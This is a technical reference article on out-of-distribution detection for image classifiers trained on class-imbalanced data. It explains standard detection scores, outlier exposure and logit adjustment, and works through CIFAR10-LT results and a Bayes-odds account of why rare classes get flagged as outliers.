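# Out-of-Distribution Detection with Imbalanced Classes

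## Out-of-distribution detection and imbalanced training data

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that belong to none of the classes a classifier has learned. A classifier assigns one of its learned classes to every input, so a network that learned ten kinds of animal and vehicle will label a photograph of brickwork as one of the ten, often with high confidence. A detector running alongside the classifier should flag such inputs and pass them to a person or a more cautious procedure. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), the name comes from Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), whose *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* also showed how to test such detectors on public datasets.

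An input is in-distribution if it belongs to one of the training classes, however rare the class, and out-of-distribution, or an outlier, if it belongs to none of them. The complete system must reject outliers and assign every other input to the right class. To decide which inputs to reject, the detector computes a single number for each one, the detection score, and compares it with a threshold. A false alarm is an in-distribution input that the detector rejects, and a missed outlier is an outlier that it accepts as a member of a training class. Moving the threshold makes one error less common and the other more common, so only a better score can reduce both.

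Researchers developed most of the standard detection scores on datasets with equal numbers of examples per class. In collections from hospitals or wildlife surveys, a few classes usually supply most of the images, and many classes have only a handful each. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Partial and Asymmetric Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition* that detectors perform markedly worse when trained on such data.

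### Four basic scores

The four scores below are post-hoc detectors, which means that they use a trained model and leave its weights alone. For an input $x$ and $K$ classes, the model computes one raw output per class, the logit $f_c(x)$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_c(x) = \frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

In all four formulas here, a higher score means a more outlier-like input. Several of the original papers use the opposite sign.

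Maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel. It uses only the probability of the winning class:

$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = -\max_c\, p_c(x)$$

Taken at face value, that probability is a poor measure of confidence. The softmax uses exponentials, so a small lead in the logits becomes a large lead in probability, and Hendrycks and Gimpel found that a digit classifier gave random noise an average top probability of 91%. The score still works tolerably as a ranking, because outliers tend to get somewhat less confidence than familiar inputs, even when both get a lot. With a classifier for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, scene photographs from another dataset received an average top probability of 72%, but the AUROC was still 95%. (AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen outlier gets a more outlier-like score than a randomly chosen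 in-distribution input; guessing gives 50%.)

The energy score uses the overall size of the logits. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) proposed it in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*:

$$s_{\text{energy}}(x) = -\log \sum_{c=1}^{K} e^{f_c(x)}$$

Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but lowers the energy by that constant. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), which evaluates detection on plant-disease images, notes that the softmax normalises away the absolute magnitude of the logits, while the energy keeps it. Liu and colleagues compare a CIFAR-10 image with a photograph of a house number. The two images have nearly the same top softmax probability, 1.0 and 0.99, but their energies differ more, at −11.19 and −7.11.

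The energy score cut the share of missed outliers from 51.0% to 33.0%, averaged over six sets of outliers, with a threshold that accepted 95% of in-distribution inputs. But average AUROC rose by only about one point, and AUROC fell on two of the six sets, textures and house numbers.

The Mahalanobis distance leaves the logits aside and uses the features, the vector $h(x)$ that the network computes just before its final layer. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, model each class as a Gaussian cloud of features with its own mean $\mu_c$. All the classes share one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how far the features spread in each direction:

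$$s_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \min_c\, (h(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (h(x)-\mu_c)$$

The score is the squared distance to the nearest class mean, scaled by a covariance that all classes share. Each mean comes from its own class's examples. The covariance pools the deviations of all training examples from their class means, so each class influences it in proportion to its size.

The nearest-neighbour distance drops the Gaussian assumption, which Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) tested and rejected for their models in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*. They scale every feature vector to length one, $z(x) = h(x)/\lVert h(x)\rVert$, store the vectors of the whole training set, and measure how far a new input lies from the $k$-th closest of them, $z_{(k)}$:

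$$s_{k\text{NN}}(x) = \lVert z(x) - z_{(k)} \rVert$$

This score reflects how densely the training data populate the area around the input. On one CIFAR-10 network it missed 29.2% of outliers on average, against 37.9% for the Mahalanobis distance, again with 95% of in-distribution inputs accepted. Results varied widely between outlier sets, with the Mahalanobis distance missing 9% of house numbers and 84% of the scene photographs in Places365. Which score looks best depends a good deal on the outliers in the test.

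### Training with examples of outliers

A model that has only ever received familiar classes has had no reason to be unsure about anything else. Outlier exposure (OE), which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) introduced in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, supplies the reason. During training the model also receives auxiliary outliers, images from outside the training classes, and the loss pushes its prediction on them towards equal probability for every class:

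$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{aux}}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\log p_c(x')\Big]$$

The first term is the usual classification loss on the labelled data $D_{\text{in}}$. The second is the cross-entropy between a uniform distribution and the model's prediction on the auxiliary outliers $D_{\text{aux}}$, which is smallest when all $K$ probabilities equal $1/K$. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.5 in the image experiments.

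The auxiliary images do not have to resemble later outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues trained on a large scrape of web images and kept it disjoint from the test outliers. For the CIFAR-10 classifier with the MSP score, the false-alarm rate when the detector caught 95% of outliers dropped from 34.9% to 9.5%. With the hundred classes of CIFAR-100, it dropped from 62.7% to 38.5%. Liu and Sun each also report a measure called FPR95, but theirs is the rate of missed outliers when the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs.

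The energy score can also be used in training, a method later comparisons call EnergyOE. Liu and colleagues replace the uniform target with a penalty on in-distribution inputs whose energy rises above one margin and on auxiliary outliers whose energy falls below another.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggested that when classes differ in size, the target for auxiliary outliers could be the class prior, meaning each class's share of the training data, instead of the uniform distribution. They did not pursue the idea because the uniform target worked well enough on their datasets.

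### Long-tailed data

Data are long-tailed when a few head classes hold most of the examples and many tail classes hold few each. The usual summary is the imbalance ratio, the size of the largest training class divided by the size of the smallest:

$$\rho = \frac{\max_c n_c}{\min_c n_c}$$

Imbalance ratios in real datasets range from 10 to over 1,000, according to *Mini-batch Sampling Strategies for Long-Tailed Image Classification* (2026). In a 2022 competition on identifying snakes from photographs, the most common species had 6,472 images and the rarest had five, a ratio of about 1,300, according to *Solutions for Fine-grained and Long-tailed Snake Species Recognition in SnakeCLEF 2022* (2022). The ratio depends only on the largest and smallest classes, so it doesn't show how the sizes of the other classes are distributed. There is also no standard number of images that separates head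 classes from tail classes, so each study sets its own threshold.

For controlled experiments, researchers take a balanced dataset and delete images. The most common recipe, which *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss* (2019) applied to the CIFAR sets, makes the class sizes fall exponentially. With the classes in order of size, class $k$ keeps

$$n_k = n_1\, \rho^{-(k-1)/(K-1)}$$

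images. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images in each of its ten classes. At a ratio of 100, each class in the long-tailed version, CIFAR10-LT, keeps about 60% as many images as the one before it. The order is alphabetical, so airplanes are the largest class and trucks the smallest. The formula gives these sizes, rounded down:

| Class | Training images | Share of training set |
|---|---|---|
| airplane | 5,000 | 40.3% |
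| automobile | 2,997 | 24.2% |
| bird | 1,796 | 14.5% |
| cat | 1,077 | 8.7% |
| deer | 645 | 5.2% |
| dog | 387 | 3.1% |
| frog | 232 | 1.9% |
| horse | 139 | 1.1% |
| ship | 83 | 0.7% |
| truck | 50 | 0.4% |

Three classes contain almost four fifths of the 12,406 training images. The test set is unchanged, with 1,000 images of every class. Trucks therefore make up 0.4% of the training images but 10% of the in-distribution test images, so the class priors in training and testing differ greatly by design.

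The class counts directly affect the distance scores. In CIFAR10-LT, the Mahalanobis mean for trucks is estimated from 50 images, while airplanes make up 40% of the examples used to estimate the shared covariance. Sun and colleagues used $k = 50$ for the balanced CIFAR-10. With the same setting on CIFAR10-LT, the 50 nearest neighbours of a new truck image must include either every truck in the training set or some images from other classes.

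Two larger datasets often appear alongside this one. CIFAR100-LT is built the same way from CIFAR-100, which has 500 images per class, so at a ratio of 100 its class sizes range from 500 to five. ImageNet-LT is a long-tailed, 1,000-class version of ImageNet, a collection of web photographs. Wang and colleagues paired it with 517,711 auxiliary outliers from 500 other ImageNet classes and 50,000 test outliers from 1,000 further classes, with no overlap between the three sets of classes. For the two CIFAR datasets, they drew auxiliary outliers from the same set of scraped web images that Hendrycks and colleagues had used.

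### Logit adjustment

Imbalance also harms ordinary classification. A model trained on a hundred airplanes for every truck learns that an ambiguous picture is probably an airplane, which is correct for its training data. Total error stays low, but the model misclassifies trucks more often than airplanes. Research on long-tailed data therefore usually aims to reduce the balanced error, the average of the per-class error rates, which gives trucks as much weight as airplanes.

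Logit adjustment is a correction for exactly this. By Bayes' rule, the probability of class $y$ given an image is proportional to $P(x \mid y)\,P(y)$: how well the image fits the class, times how common the class is. Dividing by the class prior leaves only the fit. On the scale of logits the division becomes a subtraction, and the corrected classifier picks

$$\arg\max_y \big[f_y(x) - \tau \log \pi_y\big]$$

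where $\pi_y$ is the share of class $y$ in the training data and $\tau$ sets the strength, with $\tau = 1$ the value that follows from Bayes' rule. In CIFAR10-LT this raises the truck logit by $\log 100 \approx 4.6$ relative to the airplane logit. If the model gave an image 90% for airplane and 10% for truck, the corrected figures are about 8% and 92%. A variant builds the correction into training by adding $\tau \log \pi_y$ to the logits inside the loss, so that the raw logits come out balanced.

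The derivation assumes that the model's probabilities are calibrated on the training distribution, a condition that *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) stresses. Among inputs given a 10% probability of being a truck, about one in ten should be a truck. Each class's images must also look similar in training and in use, and *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) points out that a few tail examples may represent their class poorly. If trucks are also rare in use, correcting fully to a uniform prior will produce more errors in total, and one can use the expected prior instead.

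The more important problem for a detector is that logit adjustment only compares the known classes with one another and doesn't account for inputs outside them. When Wang and colleagues added it to outlier exposure on CIFAR100-LT, classification accuracy rose from 39.3% to 42.1%, but AUROC for detecting outliers stayed at about 72.6%.

### Rare, new and changed inputs

A classifier might be trained on thousands of chest X-rays of pneumonia and a few dozen of an uncommon tumour. The tumour is a rare but known class, so the classifier should accept another X-ray of it and name the tumour. A disease missing from the training data is a new class, so the classifier should reject an X-ray of it. Distinguishing the two is difficult because the model may score both as unfamiliar, even though the training set contains examples of the tumour and none of the new disease.

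The film might instead show ordinary pneumonia but come from another hospital, with a different machine and settings. Its class is familiar, so judged by its label it is in-distribution, and rejecting it is a false alarm. Researchers do not all define outliers this way. Sun and colleagues describe them as samples whose labels do not overlap with the training labels, while *MARVEL* (Anudeep and Sundaresan, 2026), a study of medical images, includes corrupted images as well as new classes and everyday photographs. It also counts side views of the chest as outliers for a model trained on frontal views, whatever disease they show. A warning is useful in such cases because the classifier may well fail on them. But flagging a blurred film does not show that a detector can recognise a new disease, and combining the two tasks in a single score makes it hard to judge performance on either.

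Test sets can blur the distinction by accident. Researchers often take outliers from a second dataset, which sometimes contains the known classes too. If dogs are a known class, for example, a picture of a dog from the second dataset is not an outlier. For this reason, Wang and colleagues used the SC-OOD (semantically coherent OOD detection) benchmark, which sorts each test image by what it shows instead of by the dataset it came from.

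Whether a class is rare depends on its count in a particular training set. A tail class may be common in use but hard to photograph or expensive to label, so even a perfect estimate of how often a class occurs would not determine whether an input is an outlier. Some medical studies train a detector on common conditions and have it reject rare ones as outliers. This is a legitimate but different task, because a detector that does it well rejects the rare-class inputs that a detector for long-tailed data must accept.

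## Why rare classes are mistaken for outliers

Wang and colleagues measured how much class imbalance harms outlier detection by training six detectors twice, once on CIFAR-10 and once on CIFAR10-LT with an imbalance ratio of 100. All six used ResNet18, a small standard image network, and the results are averages over the six outlier sets of the SC-OOD benchmark. MSP was the only detector trained without auxiliary outliers. The other five were outlier exposure, EnergyOE, OECC, NTOM and SOFL. OECC changes the loss that outlier exposure applies to auxiliary images. NTOM adds one class for outliers and focuses training on the most informative auxiliary images, while SOFL adds several outlier classes. In the table, FPR95 is the false-alarm rate when the detector catches 95% of outliers, and all figures are percentages.

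| Detector | AUROC, balanced | AUROC, long-tailed | FPR95, balanced | FPR95, long-tailed | Accuracy, balanced | Accuracy, long-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 85.86 | 72.28 | 52.52 | 66.07 | 93.45 | 72.34 |
| OE | 96.68 | 89.92 | 14.59 | 34.80 | 92.81 | 73.30 |
| EnergyOE | 96.59 | 89.31 | 14.80 | 40.88 | 93.07 | 74.68 |
| SOFL | 96.74 | 91.13 | 14.57 | 34.98 | 89.13 | 54.42 |
| OECC | 96.27 | 87.28 | 14.77 | 45.24 | 91.95 | 60.16 |
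| NTOM | 96.92 | 92.89 | 14.95 | 29.03 | 91.44 | 66.41 |

Every detector did worse on every measure after long-tailed training. AUROC for MSP fell from 85.86% to 72.28%. Outlier exposure went from rejecting about one in seven in-distribution images to rejecting about one in three. The five detectors trained with auxiliary outliers were within 0.7 points of AUROC of each other on balanced data, but spread over more than five points after long-tailed training. Their order stayed the same, with NTOM first and OECC last.

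Some of the drop may come from the smaller training set rather than the imbalance, since CIFAR10-LT has only a quarter as many training images as CIFAR-10. The comparison does not include a balanced set of the same size, with about 1,240 images per class, which would show how much size matters. But a smaller training set alone would not explain why the problem is concentrated in particular classes.

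Wang and colleagues found that concentration by plotting the features of 100 test images per class and 100 outliers, using the networks trained with outlier exposure. After balanced training, the outliers are separate from all ten classes. After long-tailed training, horses and ships overlap heavily with the outliers, while airplanes, automobiles and birds remain separate. The plots are suggestive at best, because features with hundreds of dimensions can overlap in a two-dimensional plot even when a detector could still separate them.

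### Corrections borrowed from classification

Imbalance also harms ordinary classification, so Wang and colleagues tried adding three remedies from that field to outlier exposure. Re-weighting gives examples of rare classes more weight in the training loss. τ-normalisation rescales each class's weights in the final layer after training, because head classes tend to end up with larger weights. The third remedy is logit adjustment. The table uses the same measures as before, in percent.

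| Added to OE | AUROC, CIFAR10-LT | FPR95, CIFAR10-LT | Accuracy, CIFAR10-LT | AUROC, CIFAR100-LT | FPR95, CIFAR100-LT | Accuracy, CIFAR100-LT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 89.92 | 34.80 | 73.30 | 72.62 | 68.69 | 39.33 |
| re-weighting | 89.34 | 37.09 | 70.35 | 72.07 | 70.62 | 39.42 |
| τ-normalisation | 89.58 | 33.80 | 73.33 | 72.71 | 68.04 | 40.87 |
| logit adjustment | 89.46 | 34.94 | 73.93 | 72.56 | 68.24 | 42.06 |

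AUROC rose by at most 0.09 points. τ-normalisation lowered the false-alarm rate by 1.0 point on CIFAR10-LT and 0.65 points on CIFAR100-LT. Across six runs of plain outlier exposure, that rate had standard deviations of 0.46 and 1.07 points respectively, so the reduction on CIFAR100-LT is within ordinary variation. Re-weighting made detection worse on both datasets. These results led Wang and colleagues to develop PASCL, a training method that pushes the features of tail classes away from those of outliers.

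### Missed outliers get the labels of common classes

*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection on Imbalanced Data Distribution* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reports errors by class on CIFAR10-LT for outlier exposure, an energy-based detector and PASCL. When each detector's threshold was set to catch 95% of outliers, tail classes made up a disproportionate share of the images wrongly flagged as outliers. The test set is balanced, so this reflects a higher error rate on tail classes.

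They also looked at which classes the network assigned to the 5% of outliers that the detectors missed. Most received head-class labels. The outliers that the detectors caught showed no comparable pattern. With outlier exposure, the network's average confidence in them was between 0.11 and 0.16 whichever class it chose, close to the 0.10 of a uniform prediction. A missed outlier will therefore tend to be labeled as one of the most common classes, where one more example attracts little attention.

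Miao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition with Calibrated Outlier Class Learning*, found the same two errors in a different kind of model. They trained a classifier on CIFAR100-LT with one extra class for outliers and used the probability of that class as the outlier score. On average, the classifier gave test images from tail classes higher outlier scores than those from head classes, and it often assigned outliers to head classes with high confidence. *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning* (2025) still treats these two errors as the main difficulty in the field.

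### How class shares change the odds

Both errors follow from Bayes' rule. The derivation here is this reference's own, although it starts from a known result. Suppose that a detector trains on a mixture in which a share $q$ of the inputs is in-distribution and the rest are auxiliary outliers. Let $\pi_y$ be the share of class $y$ among the in-distribution training examples. Bayes' rule gives the odds that an input $x$ is in-distribution:

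$$\frac{P(\text{in}\mid x)}{P(\text{out}\mid x)} = \frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{\sum_y \pi_y\, p(x\mid y)}{p(x\mid \text{out})}$$

*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) shows that a network trained to tell in-distribution inputs from outliers outputs this probability if it fully minimises its expected loss. In the same ideal case, energy-based training and the probability assigned to an extra outlier class rank inputs identically.

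If an image could only be a truck, all the terms in the sum vanish except $\pi_{\text{truck}}\, p(x\mid \text{truck})$. Trucks make up 10% of CIFAR-10 but 0.4% of CIFAR10-LT, so the odds that this image is in-distribution are about 25 times lower with CIFAR10-LT, although it looks just as much like a truck. The drop comes from the makeup of the training batches. Liu, Fu and colleagues used batches of 256 in-distribution images and 256 auxiliary outliers. With CIFAR10-LT, such a batch contains on average 103 airplanes and one truck, so among training images that could be either a truck or an outlier, outliers are far more common.

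A test set with equal classes calls for different odds. Replace every $\pi_y$ by $1/K$ and leave everything else alone: the look of each class, the outliers and the share $q$. The odds then change by the factor

$$r(x) = \frac{\frac{1}{K}\sum_y p(x\mid y)}{\sum_y \pi_y\, p(x\mid y)} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_y \frac{P(y\mid x,\text{in})}{\pi_y}$$

The second form follows from applying Bayes' rule to the known classes only: $p(x\mid y) = P(y\mid x,\text{in})\,p(x\mid\text{in})/\pi_y$. The factor $p(x\mid\text{in})$ equals the sum in the first form's denominator, so it cancels. An ordinary classifier estimates $P(y\mid x,\text{in})$, the probability of class $y$ given that $x$ belongs to one of the training classes. With balanced training data, every $\pi_y$ equals $1/K$, so $r(x)=1$ and has no effect.

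Here are two inputs to a detector with three classes, whose shares of the training data are 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01.

| | Input from the rarest class | Outlier |
|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities, if in-distribution | 0.2, 0.1, 0.7 | 0.95, 0.04, 0.01 |
| Probability of in-distribution, training shares | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Odds, training shares | 0.43 | 1.50 |
| Factor $r(x)$ | 23.8 | 0.83 |
| Odds, equal classes | 10.2 | 1.25 |
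| Probability of in-distribution, equal classes | 0.91 | 0.56 |

For the rare-class input, the sum is $0.2/0.90 + 0.1/0.09 + 0.7/0.01 \approx 71.3$, almost all of it from the last term. A third of the sum is 23.8.

Before the correction, the outlier looks more familiar than the rare-class input, so any threshold that accepts the rare-class input also accepts the outlier. After the correction, the rare-class input looks more familiar, and a threshold such as 0.7 separates the two. Changing the overall share of outliers would not change the ranking, because it multiplies all odds by the same constant.

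The correction is smallest, at $1/(K\pi_{\max})$, for an input that could only belong to the largest class. Its largest possible value is $1/(K\pi_{\min})$, so the ratio between the two is always the imbalance ratio. In CIFAR10-LT the values are about 0.25 and 25. Real airplanes and outliers that resemble them therefore both lose at most a factor of four. Most of the benefit comes from raising rare-class inputs above the outliers rather than from pushing outliers down.

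The sum also shows why missed outliers get head-class labels. If an outlier looks slightly like an airplane, the airplane term adds a hundred times more to the sum than the truck term would for an equal resemblance to a truck. The outlier is therefore more likely to pass as familiar, and the classifier, which compares the same terms, will label it an airplane.

#### Scores that mix in the classifier's confidence

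MSP without auxiliary outliers doesn't estimate the odds above, but class shares still affect it. Suppose an image fits the truck class a hundred times better than the airplane class and doesn't fit any other class. After training on balanced data, a classifier that follows Bayes' rule would give truck a probability of 99%. In CIFAR10-LT, airplanes are a hundred times more common than trucks, which cancels the evidence for truck and leaves each class at 50%. MSP then scores a fairly clear truck as an uncertain input.

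Outlier exposure combines the two effects. Bitterwolf and colleagues derive the prediction that minimises its expected loss, with the weight $\lambda$ chosen to match the share of outliers:

$$p_y(x) = P(\text{in}\mid x)\,P(y\mid x,\text{in}) + \frac{1}{K}\big(1-P(\text{in}\mid x)\big)$$

The top probability therefore depends on how familiar the input seems and on how strongly the classifier's prediction favors one of the known classes. In the three-class example, it is 0.44 for the rare-class input and 0.70 for the outlier, which is again the wrong order. This may be one reason NTOM and SOFL, which give outliers their own classes, kept a higher AUROC than outlier exposure on CIFAR10-LT. However, NTOM also selects its auxiliary images, which could also contribute to its lead.

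### Why the borrowed corrections failed

Logit adjustment compares the known classes with one another, but $r(x)$ depends on a comparison with outliers. Logit adjustment can even do harm when applied to a trained outlier-exposure model. Ideally, such a model gives an outlier a probability of 10% for each of the ten classes. Dividing these probabilities by the class shares of CIFAR10-LT and rescaling raises the probability for truck to 40%, so the outlier now resembles a rare class. τ-normalisation makes a similar change to the final layer and does not improve the features that separate trucks from outliers.

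In the experiment, re-weighting lowered AUROC on both datasets. This result is harder to explain because giving each in-distribution example a weight inversely proportional to the size of its class makes the expected loss equal to the loss on a balanced dataset. An ideal network would then learn the equal-class odds with no further correction.

One possible reason is that the weights have little lasting effect on large networks. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weighting affects deep networks early in training, but its influence fades if the network can separate its training data. A network that already classifies all its examples correctly can reach a low loss under almost any weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explain this formally using the behavior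 of gradient descent. A smaller project, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), found that a weighted loss made no difference to deep networks on imbalanced CIFAR-10 data.

The explanation is incomplete. Byrd and Lipton found that batch normalisation, which ResNet18 uses, and a penalty on large weights both restore some of the effect of re-weighting. The 2025 project, however, found that the penalty did not help with imbalanced classes. Re-weighting did affect Wang and colleagues' model, whose accuracy on CIFAR10-LT fell by three points. It is also unclear whether a network can separate its training data so completely when the data includes many varied auxiliary outliers.

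The same three corrections did help when Miao and colleagues added them to a model with an outlier class. On CIFAR10-LT, AUROC rose from 89.91% to 90.45% with re-weighting, 90.95% with τ-normalisation and 91.56% with logit adjustment. On CIFAR100-LT, the gains were between 0.7 and 1.2 points. The odds formula predicts the gain from logit adjustment. When a model has $K$ known classes and one outlier class, dividing each known class's probability by its training share multiplies the odds of "in-distribution" by $\sum_y P(y\mid x,\text{in})/\pi_y$. This factor is $r(x)$ up to a constant, provided the adjustment shifts the outlier class by the same amount for every input. The results support the formula indirectly, and they come from a single network design on two small datasets.

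### The ImOOD theorem

Liu, Fu and colleagues offer their own account of the two errors, which they call ImOOD. It has the same starting point, but their correction multiplies the probability of "in-distribution" and not the odds:

$$P^{\text{bal}}(\text{in}\mid x) = \beta(x)\,P(\text{in}\mid x), \qquad \beta(x) = \sum_y \gamma_y(x)\,\frac{P(y\mid x,\text{in})}{\pi_y}$$

Here $P^{\text{bal}}$ refers to training data with equally sized classes. The factor $\gamma_y(x)$ is $1/K$ times the likelihood of $x$ in class $y$ under the balanced data, divided by its likelihood under the imbalanced data. If an input probably belongs to a tail class, dividing by a small $\pi_y$ makes $\beta$ large, which raises the probability. $\beta$ is smaller for an outlier that looks like a head class. Both corrections are in the same direction as in the odds formula.

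However, the correction can be too large. If each class looks the same in both datasets, then $\gamma_y(x)=1/K$ and $\beta(x)$ equals $r(x)$. For the rare-class input above, the corrected probability would be $23.8\times 0.30\approx 7.1$, which is impossible. This happens because the proof assumes that the overall density of inputs stays the same when the class shares change, which it generally can't. Balancing CIFAR10-LT makes trucks 25 times as common among in-distribution images, so inputs that look like trucks must become more common too.

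If the classes keep their appearance and the density is allowed to change, the exact value is

$$\gamma_y(x) = \frac{1/K}{1-P(\text{in}\mid x)+r(x)\,P(\text{in}\mid x)}$$

$\gamma$ varies between inputs but is the same for every class. In the example, it is 0.043 for the rare-class input and 0.37 for the outlier. With these values, the theorem gives 0.91 and 0.56, the same results as the odds. Liu, Fu and colleagues instead let the network learn $\gamma$ during training and add a penalty when the corrected probability exceeds one.

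The theorem alone explains very little. For any pair of balanced and imbalanced probabilities, some positive $\gamma$ makes the equation true, so no measurement could contradict it. It is testable only if $\gamma$ is fixed in advance. Liu, Fu and colleagues ran several such tests on CIFAR10-LT, starting from a detector with an AUROC of 90.06%.

| Treatment of $\gamma$ | When applied | AUROC (%) |
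|---|---|---|
| no correction | – | 90.06 |
| constant | in training | 89.75 |
| learned for each class | in training | 92.04 |
| learned for each class and input | in training | 92.23 |
| constant | after training | 90.34 |
| fitted to another model's learned values | after training | 90.86 |

With a constant $\gamma$, only the class shares have an effect, and AUROC changed by about 0.3 points in either direction. Almost all of the improvement appeared when the network learned $\gamma$. The learned version also has an extra loss term and more parameters, which may help for reasons unrelated to class shares. Error counts did become more even across classes with the full method, which suggests that it works at least partly as intended.

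These tests do not show whether the odds formula works, because a constant $\gamma$ is the wrong correction even if the formula is right. Multiplying a probability by $r(x)$ can order inputs differently from multiplying the odds by it. Liu, Fu and colleagues also trained their classifier with a logit-adjusted loss, so its raw outputs are already adjusted for equal class shares. Dividing them by the training shares, as the formula for $\beta$ does, would correct for imbalance twice. If $b_y(x)$ are the equal-class probabilities from such a classifier, the correct factor is $r(x) = 1/\big(K\sum_y \pi_y\, b_y(x)\big)$.

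Liu, Fu and colleagues also found that the learned $\gamma$ was higher for head-class inputs than for tail-class inputs. They attribute this to missing data. With few examples, a tail class appears to occupy a narrower region than it does, so the model overestimates the likelihood there. That may be true, but the exact expression for $\gamma$ gives the same pattern even when no data is missing, because tail inputs have a large $r(x)$, which makes the denominator large and $\gamma$ small. The pattern alone therefore doesn't establish the cause.

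### Too few examples to learn from

The effect of class shares would persist with unlimited data. A network trained on a hundred million airplanes and a million trucks would learn to recognize trucks very well, but it would still give them lower odds. In CIFAR10-LT, the 50 training photographs of trucks also don't cover the variety of trucks. A truck seen from an unusual angle may be far from every training example, and changing the class shares doesn't add the missing views.

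The odds formula shows how the second problem limits any correction for the first. If the classifier does not recognise a truck at all and outputs each class's share of the training data as its probability, then each term in $r(x)$ is $\pi_y/\pi_y = 1$, so the factor is one and the correction has no effect. The correction helps only with rare-class inputs that the classifier already partly recognises, and on hard datasets there are many it does not. Wang and colleagues' outlier-exposure model for ImageNet-LT classified 54.3% of head-class images correctly but only 20.9% of tail-class images.

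Correcting for class shares can also make a detector accept outliers it would otherwise reject. The quantity $P(y\mid x,\text{in})$ is the probability that an input belongs to class $y$, assuming it belongs to one of the known classes. Outliers don't, so the network has to extrapolate, and an outlier that happens to get a high truck probability will have its odds multiplied by up to 25. An error of 0.01 in the truck probability changes $r(x)$ by about 0.25, while the same error in the airplane probability changes it by 0.0025.

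Existing experiments do not show how much of the damage comes from scarcity and how much from imbalance. When Wang and colleagues reduced the imbalance ratio from 100 to 50, AUROC for outlier exposure rose from 89.8% to 93.1%, and the false-alarm rate with 95% of outliers caught fell from 34.7% to 24.7%. But the change raised both the number of truck images, from 50 to 100, and their share of the data, from 0.4% to 0.7%. To separate the causes, one could keep the 50 truck images and cut every other class to 50, which removes the imbalance but not the scarcity. One could also hold the class shares fixed and vary the total number of images.

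The evidence suggests that both class shares and the scarcity of examples matter. Logit adjustment helped the outlier-class model, which is consistent with an effect of class shares. In Wang and colleagues' plots, the features of trucks and outliers overlap. This suggests that scarcity matters too, since class shares alone need not make the two look alike to the network. Class shares could still contribute to the overlap, because learning features that matter for only one image in a batch reduces the training loss less. Correcting for class shares has not removed the problem in later work. Liu, Fu and colleagues still found uneven errors after applying their full method, and they attribute the remainder to the small number of tail examples. Having so few examples also distorts the distances between features, which affects scores that rely on those distances.

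### When rejecting rare classes is the right decision

If trucks are as rare in use as they were in training, the uncorrected odds are accurate, at least when the model is well trained and the outliers are of the expected kind and frequency. An ambiguous input is then more likely to be an outlier than a truck, so a detector that rejects it makes fewer errors in total. Calling this a failure implies that each error on a truck should count more than other errors.

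Costs make this explicit. Let $c_y$ be the cost of a false alarm on class $y$ and $c_{\text{out}}$ the cost of a missed outlier, and treat the cost of a wrong class label as a separate matter. Rejection is the cheaper choice when

$$c_{\text{out}}\,P(\text{out}\mid x) > P(\text{in}\mid x)\sum_y c_y\,P(y\mid x,\text{in})$$

With equal false-alarm costs, the sum is constant and the decision depends only on the training odds. Setting $c_y = 1/(K\pi_y)$ turns the sum into $r(x)$. So if class shares are the same in training and use, correcting CIFAR10-LT to equal classes treats rejecting one truck as being as bad as rejecting a hundred airplanes. If the shares change to $\pi'_y$, the weight on each class becomes $c_y\,\pi'_y/\pi_y$. Rare classes can deserve a higher weight because they are more common in use than in the training data, because rejecting them is worse, or both.

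The CIFAR10-LT test set has equal numbers of images from each class, so a detector that rejected every truck and nothing else would have a false-alarm rate of 10%. If the classes appeared in the same proportions as in the training data, the rate would be 0.4%. Both figures are accurate, but the smaller one may matter more to someone who has to pay for checking rejected images.

*Learning to Reject Meets Long-Tail Learning* (Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues, 2024) studies a related problem, in which a classifier may decline to answer when it is unsure, but all inputs come from known classes. If every error counts the same and every rejection carries a fixed penalty, the best policy is Chow's rule, which rejects inputs whose top class probability is below a fixed threshold. If the aim is instead a low average error across head and tail groups, Chow's rule is no longer optimal, and the best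 threshold varies from input to input. On ImageNet-LT, with tail classes defined as those with at most 20 training images, Chow's rule left a much higher error on the tail than on the head.

Their objective still applies the same penalty for rejecting a rare input as for rejecting a common one. A system could therefore reject most of a very rare class with little total penalty, and its classification errors on that class would be counted only for the few examples it accepts. Weighting classification errors equally across classes doesn't guarantee that the detector will accept rare classes, so a detector that must accept them needs a penalty for false alarms on each class.

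How heavily to penalise a false alarm depends on what happens after a rejection. If a hospital system sends rejected X-rays to a radiologist, a false alarm on a rare tumour takes up some of the radiologist's time, but the tumour still gets expert attention. In a wildlife survey that discards rejected photographs, the same error could remove the rarest species from the record.

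## Evaluating a detector trained on imbalanced data

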